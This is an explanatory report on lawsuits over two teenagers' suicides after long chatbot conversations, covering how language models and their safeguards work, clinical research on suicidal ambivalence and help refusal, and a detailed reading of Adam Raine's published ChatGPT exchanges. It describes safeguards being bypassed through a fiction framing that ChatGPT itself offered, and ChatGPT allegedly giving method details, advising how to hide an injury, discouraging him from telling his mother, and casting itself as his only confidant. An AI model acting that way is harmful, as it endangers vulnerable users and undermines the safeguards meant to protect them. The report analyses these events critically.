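# Vulnerable users who steer chatbot conversations toward self-harm

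## The deaths, the lawsuits and how the chatbots work

Some people who use chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary written language, are thinking about suicide. Two American teenagers died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots, and their parents sued the chatbots' makers. The parents allege that the products encouraged the boys and that the companies could have designed them more safely. The companies deny responsibility. As part of their response, Character.AI said that one of the boys had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them sexually explicit, and OpenAI said that the other had worked around its safeguards and broken its terms of use.

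Nover reports in *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide* that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after a long attachment to a persona on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. She told the Senate in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that hers was the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

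Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for homework help. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that the company's design choices put engagement ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*.

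Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States. Elsewhere, they can find a local number through Befrienders Worldwide, which has helplines in 32 countries, or call their country's emergency number.

Other suits followed. *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reported at least ten against the two companies by the end of 2025. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) described thirteen new complaints, covering a range of claims, in one week of October 2026.

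### How a chatbot produces a reply

Both products run on a large language model. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order, Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) quotes a legal scholar who describes such a model as a system "designed to understand and generate human language". At each step, the model only calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in the text. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply.

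Besides the user's latest message, the text that goes into the model normally includes the company's standing instructions, a description of the character if the chatbot is playing one, and the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. So the user has written a good part of the text that the next reply is based on. On Character.AI, the user may also have written the character's description. Garcia alleges that such custom characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The Florida order repeats this allegation but does not make it a finding, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case takes the plaintiff's allegations as true.

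Steering means using requests, framing or persistence to move a conversation toward replies the chatbot would not give at first. It works by changing the text the model receives as input. After two hundred hopeless messages, the model is continuing a long hopeless text, and the most likely continuation may be more of the same. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, do not change during the conversation. Most chatbots also choose tokens with some randomness, so the same message can produce advice to call a crisis line on one occasion and something quite different on another. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of what a model usually does.

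Developers train the model in two broad stages. In the first, they run it over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. The model learns grammar and facts, as well as how people talk to each other and how stories tend to go, including stories in which someone despairs. After this stage, the model simply continues text. It might follow a plea for help with sympathy or cruelty, because its training text contains both.

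The second stage turns the model into an assistant or a companion. People read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developer trains a separate model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually add example replies and written rules of conduct, and some also use clicks from ordinary users who approve of a reply.

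This stage trains the model to produce the kinds of replies that raters prefer. If they prefer replies that offer a crisis line to a person who mentions suicide, the model will offer crisis lines more often, and if they prefer warmth and agreement, it will become warmer and more agreeable. The procedure itself doesn't identify the conversations in which agreement is dangerous, so developers have to supply that knowledge through the examples they choose and the instructions they give the raters.

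### Safeguards and memory

Companies put several layers of protection around a model, and the layers fail in different ways.

Developers provide some of the protection by training the model to refuse certain requests and to make a crisis referral, which is advice to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate and guide people toward real-world help, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports the company's count of more than 100 referrals in Raine's chats. But a trained refusal is only a strong tendency. The model calculates it token by token, like every other reply, and enough text that favours compliance can outweigh that tendency. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations, according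 to the Los Angeles Times. The company has since described tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

A classifier is a program separate from the chatbot, often a smaller model, that reads messages and scores each one for a category such as self-harm. The company sets a threshold and chooses what the software does when a score exceeds it, such as blocking the reply, showing a helpline, passing the conversation to a human reviewer or only recording the score. A threshold low enough to catch people who speak indirectly also flags people who are grieving or writing a novel. *Litigation Case Study*, from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raines' lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT kept talking with Adam while self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. If that is right, the classifier was working and the weakness was in what OpenAI had arranged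 to happen after a flag.

CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* lists product changes that Character.AI announced in December 2024, after the first lawsuits. Teenagers would talk to a separate, more conservative model. A pop-up would direct users to a suicide prevention line when the site detected language about suicide or self-harm, and a notice would appear after an hour's session. Parental controls were to follow in early 2025. The site relied on users to state their own age. It had tools to stop users from trying again after failing the age check, but a child who gave a false birth date on the first try could still reach the adult model.

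Terms of use affect a chatbot's replies only if the company builds something to enforce them. Character.AI, for example, committed to ending the conversations of users who submitted content that broke its rules. Few users read the terms, but lawyers can cite them even when they are not enforced. OpenAI's filing in the Raine case, as PC Gamer quotes it, cites usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".

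Within one conversation, a chatbot can use earlier messages because they are part of its input, up to a maximum length. Memory across conversations is an added feature. The software stores notes about the user, or retrieves passages from old chats, and places them in the input of a new one. The model's weights do not change, but a conversation that looks new to the user may draw on months of history. Garcia alleged to the Senate that chatbot makers used memory to build psychiatric profiles of children and keep them attached. Memory could also improve safety by letting a chatbot connect an ambiguous question today with a conversation from last week.

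### Suicidal ideation, steering and deliberate attack

Clinicians use the term suicidal ideation for a wide range of thoughts about suicide. In passive ideation, a person wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, without thinking of doing anything about it. In active ideation, the person thinks of killing themselves. At the level of intent, the person means to act on those thoughts, with or without a settled plan. People move between these levels, sometimes quickly, and a chatbot has only their words to go by. The term alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger at a given moment. In its filing, as quoted by Insurance Journal, OpenAI points to Raine's "recurring suicidal thoughts and ideations" in the years before he used ChatGPT. The phrase doesn't specify where he was in that range when the conversations began.

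A person at any of these levels may steer a chatbot, and so may somebody who is not in distress. Security researchers, hobbyists and criminals try to make models produce forbidden output, a practice known as jailbreaking, and companies hire testers to do it before a release. These people want the output for some outside purpose, such as a published finding, a boast or a crime, and they knowingly try to beat a safeguard that is meant to protect someone else. It is meant to protect distressed users, who may want more than information and may push for weeks without a strategy.

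An attacker and a person in danger can look alike in a chat, since both may rephrase a refused request, claim a harmless purpose or ask again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings. Even if the transcripts confirm this, it does not establish which kind of user he was, because people in a crisis often hide it from their families and doctors too. The distinction matters for chatbot design. Refusals and bans are sensible responses to an attacker, who loses only the output, but a bare refusal or a closed account may end the only conversation in which a person in danger has talked about self-harm.

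### The legal claims and the user-provocation defence

A wrongful death claim lets a dead person's family or estate seek damages from someone whose wrongful act or neglect caused the death. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means that a maker didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Only the negligence claims require the family to prove that the company was careless.

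The companies have responded to such claims by arguing that the user who drew out the harmful output is responsible for it, not the model or its maker. This can be called the user-provocation defence, and OpenAI's version is the broadest. Its filing attributed Raine's death to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Insurance Journal reports.

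Character.AI's public statements did not go as far. Its head of trust and safety told CBS News, in *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, that Setzer had rewritten the most sexually graphic replies in his chats. That claim does not address the replies about suicide. The company later made the general remark that bad replies often result from users trying to elicit them.

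OpenAI separately denies that ChatGPT caused the death. That argument rests on Raine's earlier history and on the other people and events in his life, so it could succeed even if he had never pushed the chatbot toward anything. The provocation defence takes the harmful replies as given and disputes who is responsible for them. A long record of suicidal thoughts before the first chat is relevant to causation, but it doesn't show that Raine drew out what ChatGPT wrote.

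The model's behaviour can help show how much of the responsibility for the outcome belongs to the user, the model and the company. If most of it belongs to the user, harmful replies should be rare until someone works to get them, and should stop when the pushing stops. If the model has its own tendency to produce such replies, they should appear under little or no pressure, among users with little in common, and should sometimes go further than the user asked. The company's share depends on where that tendency came from and what the company knew. The company chose the training, the memory feature, the classifier's threshold and the release date, and its pre-release test results would show whether it had reason to expect harm. A court that finds fault in the model's behaviour can hold only the company liable for it, because a model cannot pay damages.

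Transcripts are the best evidence on the first two shares, but the public has seen only parts of them. OpenAI says the Raines' original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. It filed fuller transcripts under seal and reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI's maker claimed they were trade secrets.

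## What a person in a suicidal crisis is asking for

OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam Raine repeatedly got past ChatGPT's warnings. If he did, what he asked for in his messages may not have been what he wanted. Psychiatrists and psychologists were studying that difference decades before chatbots existed. Many of them start from suicidal ambivalence, which means wanting to live and wanting to die at the same time. *Ambivalence model of suicidality*, a guide for therapists, describes someone who can't bear the pain any longer but also wants to be there for their daughter.

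### The wish to live and the wish to die

Erwin Stengel, a psychiatrist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Complexity of Motivations to Suicidal Attempts* (1960) that a suicide attempt also works as an appeal to other people, whether or not the person means it as one. Doctors had long regarded an attempt only as a failed suicide. An earlier book by Stengel and two colleagues traced how families and others responded after an attempt, and the historian Chris Millard (2023) calls it the most sustained early study of that social setting. A person whose attempt is an appeal can still be in mortal danger.

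The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman, in *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* (1980), advised therapists to treat any suicidal act as an effort to stop unbearable pain by "doing something". He rated patients from 1 to 9 on perturbation (how upset they were) and lethality (how likely they were to take their own lives). He also described constriction, a narrowing of thought in which the person can see only one acceptable outcome, with death as the alternative. His treatment was to reduce the distress by almost any practical means and to help the patient see a third or fourth option. He expected lethality to fall as the distress did.

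Young people who text a helpline often describe their state similarly. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* quotes one who wrote, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die". Others told counsellors they wanted to solve their problems or end the pain, and could see no other way to do it.

Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck tested the idea of ambivalence in 1977 by asking 106 patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt about their wish to live and their wish to die separately. Half said that at the time they had wanted both to live and to die, while most of the rest said they had no longer wanted to live. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had also made the attempt with more serious intent. These results support the view that ambivalence is common, but not that it is universal. A review of *Autopsy of a Suicidal Mind*, a later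 book by Shneidman, opens with the unqualified statement that people who die by suicide do not want to die, which goes beyond what Kovacs and Beck's patients reported.

Later estimates of ambivalence depend heavily on what researchers asked. Harris, McLean and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,016 people online for *The internal suicide debate hypothesis* and found that nearly all of those at risk of suicide had debated with themselves whether to live or die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*, a review, cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had felt ambivalent about dying. But according to *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, only 41% to 50% of survivors reported ambivalence when asked about the time of the attempt itself. These questions differ because many more people could have had the debate at some point than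 were still having it when they acted.

Critics who think clinicians assume ambivalence too readily can therefore point to about half of these survivors. They can also object that some people treat a plea for help as a wish to live and a refusal of help as a hidden wish to live, so nothing the person says could count against the theory. Surveys of survivors may overstate how common ambivalence is, since the people with the weakest wish to live are the most likely to have died.

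### An index of the two wishes

Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, turned the idea into a testable score. A clinician rated each wish as absent (0), weak (1) or moderate to strong (2), then subtracted the wish to live from the wish to die. The score runs from −2 to 2, and a higher score means a stronger orientation toward death.

A patient with a strong wish to die (2) and a weak wish to live (1) scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the wish to live disappears, the score rises to 2. If it recovers fully, the score falls to 0, even though the wish to die is as strong as before. A helper can therefore lower the score without arguing the person out of wanting to die. However, the score doesn't distinguish a person torn between two strong wishes from one with no strong feelings either way, since both score 0.

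The researchers scored 5,814 psychiatric outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania and used death records to follow them for a median of ten years. Forty-four died by suicide. Each additional point on the index was associated with about 2.4 times the rate of suicide. Patients at the maximum score of 2 died by suicide at 6.5 times the rate of everyone else (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.6). The index remained a predictor after the researchers adjusted for age, earlier attempts, hospitalisation, depression, bipolar disorder and unemployment. Once the index was in the model, the rest of the standard scale of suicidal thoughts no longer improved the prediction. The index did not predict deaths from natural causes, which suggests that poor health alone did not explain its link with suicide.

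The estimate for the highest score is imprecise because only 44 patients died by suicide. The patients were also mostly white and educated. Suicide was rare even among the highest scorers. In the whole group, 0.8% died by suicide, so even at a rate six and a half times higher, roughly 95% of the highest scorers did not. Clinicians made the ratings at intake, on average about four years before a death, so a score is of little use for judging the risk on any particular night.

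*Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* recommends that clinicians ask patients to rate their wish to live and their wish to die from 1 to 10 and to give their reasons for each, then track both ratings over time. A chatbot that only responds to a person's request for help with dying gets no information about their wish to live, because the person has no reason to volunteer it.

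### How fast suicidal states change

Until about a decade ago, most researchers asked people to recall their suicidal thoughts over months or years, which hides any change within a day. Smartphones let researchers ask about these thoughts as they occurred. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) prompted two groups of adults four times a day to rate their desire and intention to kill themselves and their ability to resist. The groups were 54 people who had attempted suicide in the past year, followed for 28 days, and 36 psychiatric inpatients, followed during their stay.

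In both groups, more than a quarter of ratings differed from the next one, taken a few hours later, by at least one standard deviation of that person's own scores. Nearly every participant had at least one such jump. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because scores drawn at random from a normal distribution would jump by that much about 48% of the time. The size of the changes is more informative. Among the recent attempters, the average rating was 2.7 on a scale of 0 to 12, and the typical change between consecutive ratings was about 2.3 points. Changes within a person, rather than differences between people, accounted for about half of the variation in the recent attempters' scores and about a third in the inpatients' scores.

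Hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell along with suicidal thoughts, but they did not predict the next change in those thoughts. Kleiman and colleagues recruited the participants who had recently attempted suicide from Reddit forums, and about four in five of them were women. Participants in both groups answered only about 62% of the prompts. If they tended to skip prompts at their worst moments, the ratings miss the times that matter most.

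Estimates of how long a bad period lasts also depend on how often researchers ask about it. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts for 42 days and added bursts of much more frequent questions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023). They estimated that a period of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours using the usual spacing and 1.4 hours using the frequent questions. Their paper *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) reports that strong intent passed sooner than strong desire. These are averages from a statistical model, and a particular person's period may be shorter or longer.

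Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, asked 82 people in hospital after a suicide attempt how long they had been thinking about it. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Most of the patients had been alone during that time, though about three quarters had been in some kind of contact with another person. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, asked roughly 320 hospital patients in India the same question and found a median of 30 minutes, with the middle half of the answers between 5 minutes and 2 hours.

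All these answers were recalled after a crisis, and only by people who survived. They also measure time only from the start of the latest episode. *The forever decision* (2024), which interviewed 27 Dutch adults about their whole history, found a much slower process. Suicidal thoughts had typically begun in adolescence, and most participants had started planning long before the attempt, in one respect by a median of six years. Deisenhammer and colleagues found stronger intent in patients who had taken longer to act. A person may live with a plan for years and then act on it within an hour, so both accounts can be true of the same person.

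Suicidal thoughts also don't go away permanently for everyone. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023) note in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* that a third of people with suicidal ideation still have it two years later. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 repeated-sampling studies in *Don't Miss the Moment*. One of those studies sorted participants into five patterns, including one in which the thoughts were severe and hardly varied.

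In 1978, the psychologist Richard Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had stopped as they were about to attempt suicide, many of them decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. However, people whom a bystander can stop may have been less determined than those who died, and a search of death records can miss people who moved away. Similarly, the great majority of the Pennsylvania outpatients known to have made an earlier attempt did not die by suicide during the follow-up. Of these 717 people, 26, or 3.6%, did, which is more than four times the rate in the whole group. In the research cited in the Iranian study, 36% to 43% of survivors felt ambivalent about being alive.

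### When a person refuses help

People with more severe suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to seek or accept help, a pattern clinicians call help negation. Frank Deane, Coralie Wilson and Joseph Ciarrochi described it among university students in 2001, and found that neither hopelessness nor earlier experience of help fully explained it. Surveys like theirs measure what people say they would do, which is not always what they do. Shneidman's idea of constriction offers one explanation. Someone who can see only one way out may think a helpline is irrelevant to their problem. Shame and fear of a forced hospital stay can also discourage people from seeking help.

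If the pattern holds in a crisis, a refusal of help doesn't show that the person is safe or has made up their mind, and it may be a sign of danger. *24-Hour warning signs for adolescent suicide attempts* compared the day before an attempt with an earlier day, using interviews with 105 teenagers, some with a parent. Talking about suicide and withdrawing from other people both distinguished the day before the attempt from the earlier day. The same young person might tell someone about the danger and avoid company within a few hours.

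Lay helpers are trained to expect that the person may refuse help. Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is a short course for "gatekeepers", the teachers, colleagues and others who may be the first to notice a crisis. The helper asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Kivelä and colleagues cite research showing that asking does not plant the idea, though many people fear it will. The helper then listens, tries to persuade the person to accept help, and refers them, if possible by going with them rather than giving them a phone number.

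If the person refuses help, QPR teaches the helper to keep listening without arguing and to ask for a smaller agreement, such as staying safe until they have found help together. The helper also brings in other people the person trusts, and calls a crisis line or the emergency services if the person is in danger and still refuses. Trials of gatekeeper training have mostly measured trainees' knowledge and confidence, and there is much less evidence that it prevents suicide attempts. But QPR's guidance is clear enough to use as a standard for what chatbots do when a user refuses help, which auditors have since tested.

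A session Shneidman described shows that a suicidal person's first refusal can mean little. The patient, a composite of several real ones, was a teenager who told him that she was pregnant, could not live with the shame and intended to kill herself that day. He began to list what she could do. She rejected six options in turn, saying each time that she couldn't do that. He wrote them all down anyway, added suicide to the list, and said that there was no need to do that today. Then he asked her to rank them. She found fault with every option but ranked suicide third, and she agreed to phone the baby's father, who did not yet know she was pregnant.

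Shneidman had also refused to keep her plan secret or to let her leave with the means to carry it out. She protested that she was supposed to be able to tell a therapist anything. He replied that he could not be her partner in this, and she seemed angry for a moment and then relieved. This is his own account of a success, so it proves little about how often the approach works, but it shows a therapist taking a request seriously without granting it. He discussed suicide openly, put it on the list and spent no time telling her that it was wrong.

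A chatbot can ask directly, keep talking after a refusal and help make a list, but it can't go with anyone to a clinic or take anything out of a room.

### What a repeated request can show

A user who asks whether their family would cope without them may want information, perhaps about money or the care of a child. They may be testing whether anyone will object. Or they may be asking someone to stop them, but indirectly, so that they can take it back if the reply hurts. A calm, factual yes would answer the question about money, but a user testing for an objection would take it to mean that nobody objects.

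For many people this debate already takes place partly online. Most of the at-risk respondents in Harris and colleagues' survey said they had gone online for reasons to live or to die. People may also say more to a device than to a person. In the studies that Kivelä and colleagues reviewed, more participants reported suicidal thoughts in answer to phone prompts than in retrospective questionnaires. People may therefore tell a chatbot things they tell no one else, and may also make appeals to it in Stengel's sense. Adam Raine's parents allege that he told ChatGPT he hoped someone would find out and try to stop him.

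A person who asks again and again may not have decided to die. A chat log is a biased sample of someone's life, because people write about suicide mostly when the thoughts are strong. If those periods last an hour or two, a month of desperate messages may cover thirty bad hours and leave out the hundreds of hours in which the person felt differently. The requests also aren't independent of one another, because each one follows the chatbot's earlier replies, and a user who has met with agreement may go further the next time. The claim that the pain will never end is a prediction, and *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people often predicted their own feelings badly, and people with some psychiatric conditions did worse still.

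Repetition is still evidence of danger. In Kleiman and colleagues' study of people who had recently attempted suicide, those with the most severe suicidal thoughts on average also had the largest swings in severity. Someone who returns to the subject every night may be at much higher risk than someone who mentions it once, without being any more decided about dying. A helper who gives in to persistence because it looks like determination would be giving in to the people most at risk.

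A helper who takes this reasoning too far, and treats every question about suicide as a disguised plea, will stop hearing what people say. Some people have wanted to die for years and can explain why. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that suicide is the individual's choice, and that doctors who call it a symptom take that choice away. Shneidman conceded that a right to suicide "cannot be denied", but he thought that writers who stressed it pictured a solitary person with a single fixed wish, and he seldom met such a person in practice. Ambivalence does not settle the disagreement, because people also marry, emigrate and refuse surgery with mixed feelings, and others still respect their decisions.

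Some legal systems accept repeated requests to die as evidence of a settled will. Oregon's assisted dying law, for example, requires two spoken requests and a written one from an adult with a terminal illness. Two doctors must confirm the diagnosis and the patient's ability to decide, a doctor must explain the alternatives, and either doctor must refer the patient for counselling if a psychiatric disorder may be impairing their judgment. Repetition counts there because people who can examine the patient check the reasons for it. A general-purpose chatbot has only the messages, often from someone whose age it cannot confirm. A transcript of requests alone cannot establish that the person made a voluntary choice, and how much weight such a choice should carry is a separate ethical question.

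## Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT and OpenAI's reply

Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that a homework helper had "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's lawyers say Adam misused the product in the same conversations. The two accounts disagree about whether the chatbot or Adam moved the conversations toward suicide, and the published messages support each account at different points.

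The family's lawyers set out the conversations in the *Complaint* (2025), filed on 26 August, and again in the *First Amended Complaint*. Most of the public messages come from these two documents, so the lawyers chose them and decided where each excerpt begins and ends.

### From homework to a first mention of suicide

Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT in September and October 2024 were ordinary for a student. In September, he asked about geometry, chemistry, the Renaissance and Spanish verbs. In October, he used it to study California's driving rules. He also asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school. The family alleges that the chatbot kept praising his curiosity and offering to continue.

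In late autumn Raine asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. It explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. He told it that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. It replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk more or to help him find ways to remember them. When he called life meaningless, it named the philosophies his view resembled and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

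Adam raised all of these subjects, and ChatGPT kept each one going by asking him to say more. A good listener might have asked the same questions, and one of them led him to name a reason for living. The family objects that the chatbot never suggested he talk to anyone else. That was a missed opportunity, though a small one if he had not yet mentioned suicide.

In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts, but that it was calming to know suicide was possible if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of. It added that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out, because this can feel like regaining control. A helpline might offer the same reassurance about shame, but the remark about comfort goes further because it presents the thought of suicide as a way of coping. The quoted reply opens with "First",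 but the lawyers quote no second point, so it is unclear whether a crisis referral followed.

### January to March 2025

The family alleges that from January, Adam repeatedly asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide and it gave detailed information, sometimes with a brief crisis referral. When he asked a further question, they say, it answered that too. If this is accurate, Adam chose the subject but had to do very little to get the answers, since asking an ordinary follow-up question is hardly a workaround.

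Some of ChatGPT's replies were better. On 10 March Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and wrote that fear of the afterlife and "a little hope" held him back. ChatGPT told him that he was describing suicidal ideation. He then said that he had prepared to kill himself many times and stopped. ChatGPT answered that something was still keeping him here and that "that part of you that hesitates is worth listening to". A therapist might well have said the same to someone with mixed feelings about dying, because ChatGPT had found a wish to live in his own words and taken it seriously.

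In other messages he said he would kill himself that night. The family's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out for help each time, but they criticise it for then continuing the conversation. QPR recommends continuing to talk, but a QPR helper would also have brought in other people. ChatGPT could not alert his parents. OpenAI announced parental alerts only after the family sued, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that carried Bloomberg's report.

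Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace his relationships, and quotes it telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, obtained more of the transcript from the family. Just before that reply, Adam had called ChatGPT his only friend and written that his brother was "friends with what I show him". The fuller transcript weakens the claim that ChatGPT planted the idea that his brother did not really know him. But ChatGPT still repeated a lonely teenager's doubt back to him as fact, and presented itself as the friend who had seen everything.

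### The offer of a fiction frame

By 21 March, Adam's questions had narrowed to one method. While answering, ChatGPT volunteered that it could help if his questions were for a piece of writing, and that it was there for him if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked for something more specific, it resisted at first and gave him crisis resources. He then claimed a creative purpose, and ChatGPT supplied the details.

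This exchange gives some support to OpenAI's claim that Adam disguised his intentions. Just after receiving a referral, he gave an apparently false reason for asking, and it worked. But ChatGPT had already suggested that reason, in a reply that also allowed that he might be asking about himself. The family argues that the chatbot taught him how to get around its safeguards. "Taught" may be too strong, because he could have known the excuse already or used it in an earlier conversation, though none of the messages the lawyers quote shows this.

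Eleven days earlier, he had told ChatGPT that he had prepared many times to kill himself. The family alleges that the chatbot had his full history when it accepted his excuse that he was writing fiction. Memory carries over only notes or selected passages, so it is uncertain how much of that history reached the model. If the model received even a one-line summary of it, that should have outweighed the excuse.

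### The reported attempts and the advice about his mother

Early on 22 March, Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide and felt like an idiot. ChatGPT replied that he was not an idiot and described his going through with the plan as the opposite of weakness. The family alleges that it then discussed technical details of the attempt. Adam wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who knew.

Two days later Adam reported a second attempt, sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT suggested how he might hide it. He later wrote that he had deliberately tried to let his mother see the injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and that he was not invisible to the chatbot. Adam had expressed disappointment, but it was ChatGPT that explained his mother's silence as a failure to see his pain.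 The quoted reply doesn't mention that she might not have noticed the injury, or might have noticed it and not known what to say.

On 27 March he reported a third attempt. ChatGPT warned him that he could be in serious danger even though he felt fine, and rightly suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

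A counsellor might say something similar to a young person whose parent had reacted badly. But a counsellor who knew the young person had attempted suicide that day would also find another adult and help them get in touch, and ChatGPT's quoted advice does not name one. The lawyers do not quote the message ChatGPT was answering, so Adam may have asked whether to tell his mother more, or he may have already said that he would not.

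Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. Adam was explicitly describing the kind of appeal to other people that Stengel had described. ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign out and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to think through who might be safest to talk to if he ever wanted to speak to someone in real life, and also to keep the matter between the two of them.

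Asking a person in danger to put something away can be reasonable. Adam wanted someone to step in, so a safe reply would have done that and also helped him tell a person directly that night. ChatGPT instead discouraged his appeal and put itself in the place of the people he hoped would see it. Of all the published exchanges, this one is the hardest to blame on pressure from the user, because Adam was steering the conversation toward rescue.

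### April 2025

On 4 April, Adam sent photographs of fresh injuries, and ChatGPT gave first-aid advice. He told it to shut up and said the injuries were minor, and in response it turned to talking about his depression. When he later asked whether he should have the injuries checked, it suggested medical attention.

Two days later, Raine and ChatGPT discussed how a suicide might look. The family alleges that ChatGPT praised his plan in literary terms. TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, attributes a phrase romanticising the suicide to the chatbot, while Tuquero attributes it to both of them.

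On 7 April, Raine called his suicide inevitable but also wrote that he would like to go to the first day of school and "maybe see if anything changes". His message left open the possibility that he would live if something changed. ChatGPT told him that this made complete sense, then described his death as if it were already settled.

In the early hours of 10 April, Adam Raine wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT answered that their grief did not oblige him to stay alive, and offered to help him write them a letter, which he had not requested in the quoted message. The *First Amended Complaint* places this exchange five days before his death in its opening summary, but the day before in its detailed chronology.

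The family alleges that in the final conversation, early on 11 April, ChatGPT answered practical questions about his preparations and offered to improve them. It also invited him to talk about the reasons for his questions. When he made his purpose plain, it said it understood what he was asking and continued. It mentioned a date in August that he had earlier given for his death. His mother found his body a few hours later.

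### What the message counts can show

According to the family, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. This ratio is a poor measure of whether ChatGPT steered the conversations toward suicide, because its replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer. In the exchange about his brother, Tuquero counted 384 words in the reply, and the lines she quotes from Adam come to 32. If that exchange were typical, ChatGPT would have used the word less often per word written than he did. Crisis referrals also raise its total, since many of them contain the word "suicide". It would be more useful to count who raised the subject first in each conversation, and how often a reply supplied something Adam had not asked for.

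The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Over roughly the same period, by the family's figures, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. The flags therefore amounted to about 1% of his weekly chats at both points (two or three in about 250, then 20 in about 2,100). So the increase may reflect how much more he was writing, rather than a change in what he wrote. It should still have caused alarm, because someone who sends 20 such messages in a week needs help regardless of what else he sends.

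The *First Amended Complaint* presents these scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems tracked in real time. But the family's lawyers could have obtained similar scores after his death by running his saved chats through the moderation software that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Those scores would show what the company could detect, which matters for the design claim, but not what it saw in March 2025. The final photograph reportedly scored 0% for self-harm, so the software could also miss an emergency that a person would have recognised.

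### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It mainly argues that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its argument about misuse is a fallback, which begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", as quoted in a Sky report carried by Radio Royal, a British hospital radio station.

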